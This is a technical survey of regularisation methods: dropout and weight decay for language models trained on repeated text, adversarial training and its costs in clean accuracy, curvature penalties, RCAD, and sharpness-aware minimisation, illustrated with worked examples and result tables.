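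The networks without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. They also scored higher on a grammar test and, after fine-tuning, on question answering, and marginally higher on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was worse than none. In a separate comparison on the larger Pythia, averaged over three runs, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3. The paper plots the losses but doesn't give the differences as numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

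The number of training tokens is also unclear. Liu, Bauer and Manning report about 1.1 trillion tokens for 1.5 million updates, but their stated batch sizes imply about 98 billion tokens for the smaller Pythia and 12 billion for the larger one.

They also edited facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method worked better on networks pretrained without dropout, while another worked equally well on both kinds. They propose that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, and an edit has to change all of them. They did not look for these copies directly, so this remains a hypothesis.

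### Stronger weight decay for repeated text

High-quality text is scarce in many fields, and computing power is growing faster than the supply, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. A few repeats do little harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models without dropout or weight decay and found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. With 1 billion unique tokens, a 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest held-out loss after about 15 passes, and a 2-billion-parameter model after about 4.

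Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, worked with only 200 million tokens of web text. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, increasing the model size about tenfold improved the validation loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each size:

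| Parameters | Best weight decay | Passes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

With these settings, the loss fell with every increase in model size. The fitted curve falls from about 3.8 for the smallest model to about 3.5 for the largest. Repeated runs of the 300-million-parameter model varied by only about 0.008, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

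Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured both the cost and the benefit of weight decay. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their simplest formula predicts the loss of a single pass over the same total number of tokens, all fresh, and then adds an overfitting penalty,

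P · R · N/U,

where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The coefficient P fell from 0.0231 at a weight decay of 0.1 to 0.0071 at 1.0, a drop of about 70%.

The next table applies their fitted values to a model with 250 million parameters that processes 1.6 billion tokens in total. The losses are calculations from the formula, not results of individual training runs.

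| Weight decay | 1.6 billion fresh tokens, seen once | 100 million tokens, seen 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.07 | 3.94 |
| 0.5 | 3.08 | 3.56 |
| 1.0 | 3.16 | 3.42 |
| 3.0 | 3.63 | 3.66 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increases the loss on fresh text by 0.09 and reduces it on repeated text by 0.51. At 3.0, repetition does almost no harm, but the loss on fresh text is so high that the model is worse than at 1.0. Lovelace and colleagues did not train a model without weight decay, so the higher loss on fresh text doesn't contradict D'Angelo and colleagues. A little decay may still help the optimiser, even if ten times as much worsens the fit.

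Lovelace and colleagues also trained models at the size and number of passes given by a more detailed version of their formula for each decay strength. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 20.34 at a decay of 1.0 and 23.13 at 0.1, a loss difference of 0.13. With twice as many unique tokens and the same compute, the weaker decay did slightly better, at 18.52 against 18.75. Strong decay helped only when there was a lot of compute for the amount of text.

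*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme test that supports the same conclusion. Removing weight decay severely worsened the validation loss of 1-billion-parameter next-token models trained for 96 passes over the same 1 billion tokens.

It is less clear whether dropout would help as much with repeated text. Kim and colleagues expected it to help but did not try it. Two experiments that added noise to the *input* offer indirect evidence. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at the 16th pass and then rose. When they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones during training, the minimum was 3.841, at the 28th pass.

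Chai and Xiong randomly varied how words split into tokens. Compared with fixed splitting, this raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte of text after one pass through the data and by 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and by 0.154 after sixteen. By the gap argument, dropout should also hurt with few passes and help with many, although neither experiment tested dropout.

Fine-tuning usually means several passes over a small dataset, so a model can overfit even if it showed almost no overfitting in pretraining. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes this for further pretraining on a small specialised dataset, where repeated passes first improve the model and eventually degrade it. Liu, Bauer and Manning used dropout when fine-tuning all their models, including those they had pretrained without it. They set it to 0.1 for two passes over question-answering data and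 0.15 for three passes over sentence-pair data, but did not compare this with fine-tuning without dropout.

### Resistance to attack

None of these language-model experiments measured accuracy under adversarial attack. When Lovelace and colleagues write that weight decay improves robustness, they mean that the model tolerates repeated data better.

Smaller weights do not guarantee resistance to perturbations. In a linear two-class model that predicts from the sign of w · x, multiplying all the weights by 0.8 reduces both the effect of a perturbation on the score and the score it has to overturn by 20%, so exactly the same perturbations succeed. Weight decay or dropout could make this model more robust only by changing the relative sizes of its weights. Testing whether either regulariser makes a deep network more robust requires a strong attack on models trained with and without it.

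### Choosing the rate and the strength

The evidence favours a dropout rate of zero for single-pass pretraining. The original 2012 proposal used 0.5, while the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, from 2019 and 2020, used 0.1. For fine-tuning, 0.1 is a reasonable starting point to compare with zero.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay in language-model training. When training repeats the text, the search should extend well above that value. Kim and colleagues tried doublings of 0.1 and changed one setting at a time until no neighbouring value of weight decay, learning rate or number of passes over the data gave a lower validation loss. When they reused the smallest model's best decay for the larger models, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. The best decay increased with model size and decreased with the amount of unique text.

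Changing the learning rate η without adjusting the decay λ also changes the strength of the regularisation, because each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. At a learning rate of 0.003, a weight with no gradient would halve in about 144 updates with a decay of 1.6, and in about 2,300 with a decay of 0.1.

With too little regularisation, the validation loss rises while the hard-label training loss keeps falling, or a larger model does worse than a smaller one on the same data. With too much, both losses end up higher than they would at a weaker setting. Settings can only be compared once training ends. Kim and colleagues found that under strong weight decay, both losses fell much more slowly at first and then dropped quickly near the end, so anyone comparing them halfway through would have chosen the worse setting.

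A small gap between the losses on seen and unseen text is not enough to show that the regularisation strength is right. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on to the next, the gap almost disappeared, but the loss on unseen text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

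## Training on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training perturbs each training input within a small radius to maximise the network's loss, then trains the network to give the original label. This raises robust accuracy but usually lowers clean accuracy. RCAD (Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions), which Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Unlearning* (2022), is meant to improve clean accuracy. It moves the input about ten times as far as adversarial training does and trains the network to be uncertain there.

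### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over w of the average of [ max over δ within radius ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ].

Here w stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its label, δ for the change to the input and L for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

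Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network in reasonable time, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name increases the loss. For each mini-batch, the program:

1. starts from the original input, or from a random point within the radius
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value, holding the weights fixed
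3. moves each value up or down by a fixed step α, according to the sign of its gradient
4. brings any value that has moved further than ε back to the edge of the allowed range
5. repeats operations 2 to 4 a set number of times
6. updates the weights once, using the loss at the final perturbed input.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of length ε.

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and receives the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) with label +1. The score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the right class has a probability of 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. The gradient with respect to the input is −0.25 times the weights, or (−0.50, 0.25, −0.125). With α = 0.1, the first step moves the input to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), where the score is 0.75 and the loss is 0.39. A second step would move it to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), where every value is 0.2 from its original. If the radius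 is 0.15, the program brings the input back to (0.45, 0.45, 0.25), where the score is 0.575 and the loss is 0.45. Further steps don't change the result.

The score has dropped by 0.525, the radius (0.15) times the sum of the absolute weights (3.5). For a linear classifier, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with this product subtracted from every example's score for the right class.

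In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so PGD can end at different points depending on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the end points lay far apart but had almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated, more damaging perturbations.

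### Why both training losses rise

Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss, which is the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations of each input. These include leaving the input unchanged, so the adversarial loss is never lower than the hard-label loss of the same network. In the example above, the adversarial loss is 0.45 and the hard-label loss is 0.29. The difference does not measure how well the network fits the original images.

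The hard-label loss also tends to rise because adversarial training penalises confidence on examples that an attack can still flip. Suppose the same classifier gives another example a score of 0.4, and the worst perturbation lowers it to −0.125, so the attack succeeds. Doubling all the weights would double both scores. This would reduce the loss on the original input, which ordinary training minimises, from 0.51 to 0.37. But it would raise the loss on the perturbed input, which adversarial training minimises, from 0.76 to 0.83. When attacks succeed on many training examples, adversarial training therefore keeps the logits small.

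Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, observed the same loss of confidence in deep networks. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbation radii of 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale and measured its margins. A margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. As the radius grew, the margins on test images clustered more closely around zero. Small margins leave less room for sudden changes in prediction, but they also put more ordinary images just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

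Wen and colleagues also found that a larger radius reduced the gap between training and test risk, measured with a margin-based loss, on three datasets, but clean accuracy still fell. Adversarial training regularises, but on clean data the smaller gap usually does not make up for the poorer fit.

### What adversarial training discards

Adversarial training can discard useful information, as a calculation with a linear classifier shows. Suppose one input value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Another 400 values each have a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. All the noise is independent. The best classifier for clean data combines all the values and is right about 99% of the time, but an adversary that can change each value by up to 0.15 can cut its accuracy to about 27%. Adversarial training against these changes gives the 400 weak values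 no weight, because each unit of weight would add 0.10 to the average score for the right class but let the adversary subtract 0.15. The resulting classifier uses only the first value and is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

Wen and colleagues doubt that proofs about linear models carry over to neural networks, so the question is whether real images contain many such weak but useful signals. Ilyas and colleagues found that they do. In their relabelling experiment, networks scored as follows on the ordinary test set, in per cent:

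| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is a harder test than the one with random classes. If every dog is relabelled "cat", for example, the visible dog features consistently point to the wrong answer on the test set, so the network can score well only by learning the small alterations. With random classes, a little information about robust features can leak through the alterations and account for part of the accuracy.

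A second experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded almost as it did to the training image. They gave the new image the training image's label, then trained a fresh network on the new images without adversarial attacks. It had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test images. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, the fresh network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

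Together, the two experiments imply that an adversarially trained network has discarded signals that predict the label on new images, not just noise in the training set. The network does not necessarily have fewer features, since Bereska and colleagues sometimes counted more after adversarial training. Non-robust features also may not explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights rather than predictive features.

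### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report how the same architecture performs without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 models from a public leaderboard. The table covers those for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture. The Euclidean radius limits the overall length of the change, not the change to each colour value.

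| Dataset and radius | Models | Mean difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

These comparisons are not controlled experiments. The baselines come from other people's training runs, and some of the robust models used extra data, without which their drop in accuracy would be larger.

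Bunzel could match 184 robust models to a baseline with the same or a similar architecture, and only two of them beat it, both by 0.4 points. Neither is good evidence that a model can become robust without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model's baseline is a different network, and the ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, so a better recipe could account for the difference on ImageNet.

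With very little data, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy. Setlur and colleagues trained the same network on subsets of CIFAR-100, ten times per setting, with and without one-step adversarial training. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 11.9% to 13.2% with 500 examples, but lowered it from 18.9% to 18.4% with 1,000 and from 76.4% to 73.2% with all 50,000. This may be because a network with only five examples per class overfits so much that losing some useful features matters less. Label smoothing helped slightly more with 500 examples (13.5%) and still helped with 50,000 (77.4%).

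Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial problem in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile solution, while adversarial training finds the one that is both accurate and robust. Whether the two goals conflict therefore depends on the data, and they do conflict on standard image benchmarks.

### Robust overfitting

An ordinary classifier can usually keep training long after it has fitted its training set without much harm to its test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for robust accuracy, which is accuracy on attacked test inputs. Robust accuracy gets worse while the adversarial loss on the training data keeps falling, an effect called robust overfitting. They saw large drops in robust accuracy on four image datasets, including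 ImageNet, and with both maximum-norm and Euclidean perturbations.

Stopping training early matched the gains of nearly every improved version of adversarial training published up to then. None of the other remedies tested, including regularisation and data augmentation, did significantly better on its own.

Anyone using adversarial training should attack a validation set at regular intervals and keep the weights with the best robust accuracy. Clean validation accuracy is the wrong criterion because it can stay level or improve while robust accuracy falls. A new method also has to beat an early-stopped baseline, because its apparent gain may otherwise come only from stopping at a better time.

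### The best results on a public leaderboard

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. In early April 2026, these models were in first place:

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |
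| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 50 million synthetic |

The CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024 and the CIFAR-100 model from 2023. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same two at the top. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the leading model had 6,000 synthetic images for every real one. The leaderboard does not count synthetic images in its "extra data" column.

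MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already trained robust network, ranks second on both lists. It scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, higher than the first-place model, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the added operation. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, the same kind of attack lowers its score from 44.78% to 42.25%. A MeanSparse model also has the highest AutoAttack score that Bunzel reports for ImageNet (62.12% at radius 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy), which may be too high for the same reason.

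### Cheaper penalties on the loss surface

Ten PGD steps need ten extra backward passes for every weight update. Several groups therefore tried to get the same effect from a penalty on how the loss changes around each training input.

The simplest candidate penalises the size of the input gradient. For a very small radius ε, an adversary can raise the loss by at most about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so shrinking the gradient ought to help. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, wrote that such penalties had either not given significant robustness on complex datasets or not been thoroughly tested. A small gradient at the input is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. It can also produce gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative.

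Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead penalised curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the loss at an input is 0.10 and has a slope of 1 there, and a two-class model errs once the loss reaches 0.69. An adversary has to move the input by 0.59 if the loss is a straight line, but only by 0.26 if the curvature is 10.

Their penalty, CURE, is the squared difference between the loss gradient at the input and the gradient a short step away in the direction of its sign. It takes two backward passes, and they applied it for 20 epochs to networks that had already trained normally. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%, about as much as with adversarial training, which takes more computation. For a larger network, they checked for gradient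 masking with 100-step PGD and an attack that uses no gradients, and neither lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) searched within the radius for the point where the loss differs most from a straight-line prediction, and penalised that difference. They trained the same network with each method on CIFAR-10 and attacked the trained networks at 8/255. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

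| Training | Clean | Weaker attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 56.76 | 48.79 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 45.43 |
| Local-linearity penalty | 86.83 | 54.24 | 51.13 |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weaker attack, but its accuracy drops eight points under the strongest one, compared with three points for the local-linearity penalty. On ImageNet, training with the penalty was five times faster than adversarial training and reached 47% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255, a record in 2019.

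Qin and colleagues also showed why training with fewer PGD steps to save time is risky. With one or two steps, the loss around the training inputs became extremely irregular, which makes adversarial examples harder for gradient attacks to find without removing them. With four or more steps, the loss stayed close to linear.

The penalties did not replace adversarial training, which the leading models of 2026 combine with large networks and millions of synthetic images. But the work on curvature helped explain how adversarial training affects the loss, and showed that a network that seems robust needs testing with attacks much stronger than those used to train it.

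### Perturbing a language model's hidden vectors

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training cannot change a word by a small amount such as 4/255, but it can perturb the embeddings or the activations of a later layer. The nested objective stays the same, with the radius measured in embedding or activation space. For a chat model, the desired output can be a refusal, so that the model learns to keep refusing a harmful request when its activations are perturbed. A gradient step changes every position in the text at once and takes far less compute than searching through possible word substitutions.

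A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real text, so robustness within a given distance of the original embeddings does not guarantee robustness to reworded inputs, which may lie much further away. In the *Flooding-X* experiments on film reviews, training on perturbed embeddings only slightly improved robustness to word substitutions. Tests of this kind of training need attacks that use real text.

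### RCAD and uncertainty far from the data

RCAD moves each training input x to

x̃ = x + α∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It then minimises

L(x, y) − λH(x̃).

The first term is the ordinary hard-label loss at the original input. H is the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities at the distant point, −Σ p ln p. It is zero when the network assigns all probability to one class and largest when it assigns every class equal probability. λ sets the weight on this entropy.

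Setlur and colleagues used a step size of about 0.5, compared with about 0.05 in the adversarial methods they tested. After a step that large, the image no longer resembles the original. They reason that the original label is no longer justified, so the network should not be confident about any class.

The reported loss can be negative. With ten classes the maximum entropy is 2.30, so at λ = 0.02 a network with a hard-label loss of 0.01 could have an objective of 0.01 − 0.046 = −0.036. The entropy term may still raise the hard-label loss if lowering confidence at the distant points also lowers confidence at the training points.

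Label smoothing reduces confidence at the training inputs themselves, while RCAD keeps the one-hot target there and reduces confidence at distant points. Where confidence is reduced appears to matter more than the formula used to reduce it. When Setlur and colleagues applied label smoothing at RCAD's distant points, it did about as well as RCAD, or slightly better, on a few datasets. It did clearly worse when they applied it at nearby adversarial points.

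Adding RCAD to four existing methods (data augmentation, label smoothing, MixUp, and CutOut combined with CutMix) improved accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons across six image datasets, with ten runs per setting. Training took at most 1.3 times as long. With 2,000 CIFAR-100 examples, adding RCAD to label smoothing raised accuracy from 29.2% to 32.2%. The gains shrank with more data and larger networks. On the full CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, RCAD raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 81.4%.

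#### Unlearning noise in a linear model

Setlur and colleagues explain the gains with a linear two-class problem. One input value carries the true signal, and the rest are noise that happens to correlate with the labels in a small training set. Ordinary training puts weight on both the signal and the noise.

Suppose the weights are 0.8 on the signal and 0.6 on one noise value, and an example of class +1 has the values (0.5, 1.0). Its score is 1.0. For the margin loss in the analysis, the gradient points directly against the weights, so a step of 0.7 moves the example to (−0.06, 0.58). The signal has almost vanished, but most of the noise remains. The score is now 0.30, and to become less certain the model has to bring it closer to zero, which it can do effectively by reducing the noise weight. With a step of 0.01, the example hardly moves, and reducing confidence lowers the signal weight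 too.

Reducing confidence along adversarial directions (RCAD) provably drives the classifier's noise weights towards zero, given enough data, a clear enough signal and a suitable step size. In a simulation with 20 examples and eight noise values, ordinary training levelled off at about 70% test accuracy, while RCAD with a step size of 0.7 reached 100%. A step size of 0.01 made the classifier rely on noise more than ordinary training did. Step size also mattered for image classifiers trained on 2,000 CIFAR-100 examples, where RCAD helped only at roughly 0.5 or more.

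The argument depends on the assumption that adversarial directions consist mainly of accidental correlations. This fits poorly with the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, where changes in such directions carried enough real information for 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial directions can contain both. A network probably relies more on accidental correlations when it has little training data, which would explain why RCAD helps most in that setting. Higher test accuracy alone is not enough to determine which features a deep network has unlearned.

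#### RCAD under attack

An appendix to the RCAD paper compares accuracy with and without an attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent. ME-ADA, in the third row, trains on perturbed images chosen to have high loss and high entropy, but keeps their original labels.

| Training | CIFAR-100, 2,000 examples | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.5 / 24.7 | 76.4 / 67.4 | 95.2 / 88.3 |
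| Adversarial (FGSM) | 27.1 / 27.2 | 73.2 / 73.1 | 93.1 / 92.9 |
| ME-ADA | 29.4 / 27.6 | 77.1 / 74.8 | 95.6 / 93.1 |
| RCAD | 30.4 / 28.1 | 77.3 / 74.5 | 95.7 / 93.0 |

RCAD seems to match adversarial training against one-step FGSM without losing clean accuracy, but the attack was weak enough that even the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 88.3% accuracy. In the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, FGSM at 4/255 reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 38.0% accuracy, and 20-step PGD at the same radius reduced it to 0.2%. The RCAD results therefore show resistance to a very weak attack and give no estimate of robust accuracy at a standard radius.

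Setlur and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. RCAD beat ordinary training throughout, by around 25 points on some corruptions, and did about as well as ME-ADA with half the computation.

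## Training with perturbed weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then trains the network to keep its loss low even after that change. Adversarial training does the same with small changes to each input. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proposed SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to improve ordinary test accuracy rather than resistance to attack.

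The problem SAM tries to solve is

min over w of [ max over δ of length at most ρ of L(w + δ) ],

where w stands for all the weights, δ for a change to them, L for the training loss and ρ for the radius. Sharpness is the amount by which the loss can rise within that radius.

### One update, two gradients

Finding the exact maximum would take far too long, so SAM makes a single step uphill. For each mini-batch, the program:

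1. computes the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w
2. moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖
3. computes the gradient g′ of the same mini-batch's loss at that point
4. goes back to w and updates it to w − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is ½(10a² + b²), which is ten times steeper along a than along b. At the weights (0.03, 0.4), the loss is 0.0845 and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. With ρ = 0.05, the uphill move is (0.03, 0.04), which leads to (0.06, 0.44), where the loss is 0.1148 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.44). SAM applies this gradient at the original weights. With a learning rate of 0.05, it moves them to (0, 0.378), while ordinary gradient descent moves them to (0.015, 0.38). SAM's step is twice as long as gradient descent's along a, but only a tenth longer along b.

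Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain why it can help to compute a gradient at one set of weights and apply it at another. They plotted the loss around the weights of networks in training and found that, from the original weights, g′ usually points closer to the nearby point with the highest loss than g does. In the example, a move of length 0.05 along g′ raises the loss to 0.117, against 0.115 along g. A step opposite to g′ therefore takes the weights away from high-loss regions more directly than a step opposite to g.

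### Loss plus ρ times the gradient norm

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately L(w) + g · δ. Among all changes of length ρ, the one parallel to g makes the product g · δ largest, and the product is then ρ‖g‖. SAM's objective is therefore approximately

L(w) + ρ‖g‖,

the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. In the example this gives 0.0845 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1095. The true loss at the perturbed weights is higher by 0.0053, because the gradient itself grows on the way up. That remainder is the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

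The approximation also explains the update rule. The gradient of ‖g‖ is Hg/‖g‖, so the gradient of the penalised loss is g + ρHg/‖g‖. Moving the weights by δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, which equals ρHg/‖g‖, so the gradient at the perturbed weights is approximately the gradient of the penalised loss. SAM therefore gets the effect of the penalty without calculating second derivatives. It omits the dependence of δ on w, which has an effect of order ρ² as long as the gradient is not close to zero.

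*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) extends the derivation to other ways of measuring the size of δ. For instance, if no weight may change by more than ρ, the penalty is ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as it was for input perturbations limited in the maximum norm.

### A sharp valley and a flat one

Suppose the loss has two valleys. One is sharp, with a loss of 50x² at a distance x from its lowest point (curvature 100, minimum 0). The other is flat, with a loss of 0.05 + 0.5x² (curvature 1, minimum 0.05). The ordinary training loss is lowest at the bottom of the sharp valley. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. With ρ = 0.05, that loss is 50 × 0.0025 = 0.125 at the bottom of the sharp valley and 0.05 + 0.00125, or about 0.051, at the bottom of the flat one. SAM's objective is therefore lowest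 in the flat valley, where the hard-label training loss is 0.05 instead of 0.

When ρ is below about 0.032, the sharp valley has the lower worst-case loss, so SAM's objective favours the same solution as the ordinary objective.

The example also shows a weakness of the penalty formula. The gradient is zero at the bottom of both valleys, so L + ρ‖g‖ is 0 in the sharp valley and 0.05 in the flat one, which favours the sharp valley. Only the curvature term separates them correctly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) base their criticism of SAM on this in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*. They argue that flatness concerns second derivatives, but the gradient's length dominates SAM's objective for most of training.

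A lower objective in the flat valley also doesn't guarantee that training will end there, because each update uses only local information. On a two-dimensional test function with one sharp and one flat minimum, Chen and Zhou found that both SAM and ordinary gradient descent could get stuck in the sharp one.

A network stuck in the sharp valley may still have a higher training loss under SAM. With a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent reaches the bottom in one step. SAM computes its gradient 0.05 further up the slope, so it overshoots and eventually oscillates between 0.05 and −0.05, where the loss is 0.125. In the flat valley, the oscillation spans only about 0.0005 from side to side and hardly affects the loss. A higher hard-label loss under SAM can therefore mean either that the weights have found a flatter region or that they are oscillating in a sharp one.

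### Cost and cheaper variants

Each SAM update computes two gradients, so an epoch takes about twice as long as in ordinary training. SAM is still much faster than adversarial training with ten attack steps, but the added time is substantial for a large network.

Several variants of SAM need less computation. ESAM perturbs only a random part of the weights and computes the second gradient on a selection of the examples. LookSAM does the extra calculation only once every few updates and reuses part of the result in between. Momentum-SAM takes its uphill direction from earlier gradients, so it needs only one new gradient per update. ESAM does not seem to lose accuracy. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, its accuracy was 80.71% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, compared with 80.17% for SAM, and 77.02% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, compared with 76.70% for SAM.

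SAM can also be switched on late in training. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and changed to SAM at epoch 160. The final accuracy differed only slightly from that of training with SAM throughout. If training lasts 200 epochs, the late switch needs 1.2 times as many gradient computations as SGD alone, while SAM throughout needs twice as many.

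Other variants use about as much compute as SAM but aim for better results. XSAM, by Chen and Zhou, searches more carefully for the nearby point with the highest loss. Once per epoch, it measures the loss at 20 to 40 points on an arc through the directions of g and g′, picks the angle with the highest loss, and steps away from that direction until the next search. The searches lengthened 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-100 by only a little, from 2.40 to 2.43 hours. LE-SAM, by Wang and colleagues, replaces the fixed radius with σ/‖g‖, where σ is the loss increase the user wants from the perturbation. With σ = 0.1, a gradient of length 0.5 gives a radius of 0.2, and a gradient of length 2 gives 0.05.

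Zhong and colleagues changed the shape of the perturbation by limiting how much it can stretch the input to each layer. They combined it with Muon, an optimiser whose steps are measured in the same way. On ImageNet, this combination gave the best validation accuracy of the methods they tried, for both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. The new perturbation helped least with an ordinary optimiser.

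### Gains in test accuracy

SAM raises clean accuracy on standard image benchmarks more reliably than flooding does. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Tiny ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and only 200 classes.

| Data | Network | SGD | SAM | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.31 | 96.52 | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.31 | 80.17 | Wang and colleagues |
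| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.55 | 80.93 | Chen and Zhou |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet-110 | 81.88 | 84.46 | Wang and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 57.02 | 62.81 | Chen and Zhou |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.02 | 76.70 | Wang and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.81 | 78.54 | Wang and colleagues |

The two groups report nearly the same gain on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, about two points, and repeated runs differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. On ImageNet the gain shrinks to 0.7 points. SAM also helped when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, raising its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88.31% to 89.34%.

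For comparison, label smoothing raised accuracy on the full CIFAR-100 by one point in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, which used a different training recipe.

These figures probably make SAM look slightly better than it is. Chen and Zhou tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM and reused those settings for SGD where they could. They also gave SGD's steps the length of SAM's gradient. Any comparison over equal numbers of epochs gives SAM twice the computation, so a comparison at fixed computation would run ordinary training for twice as long.

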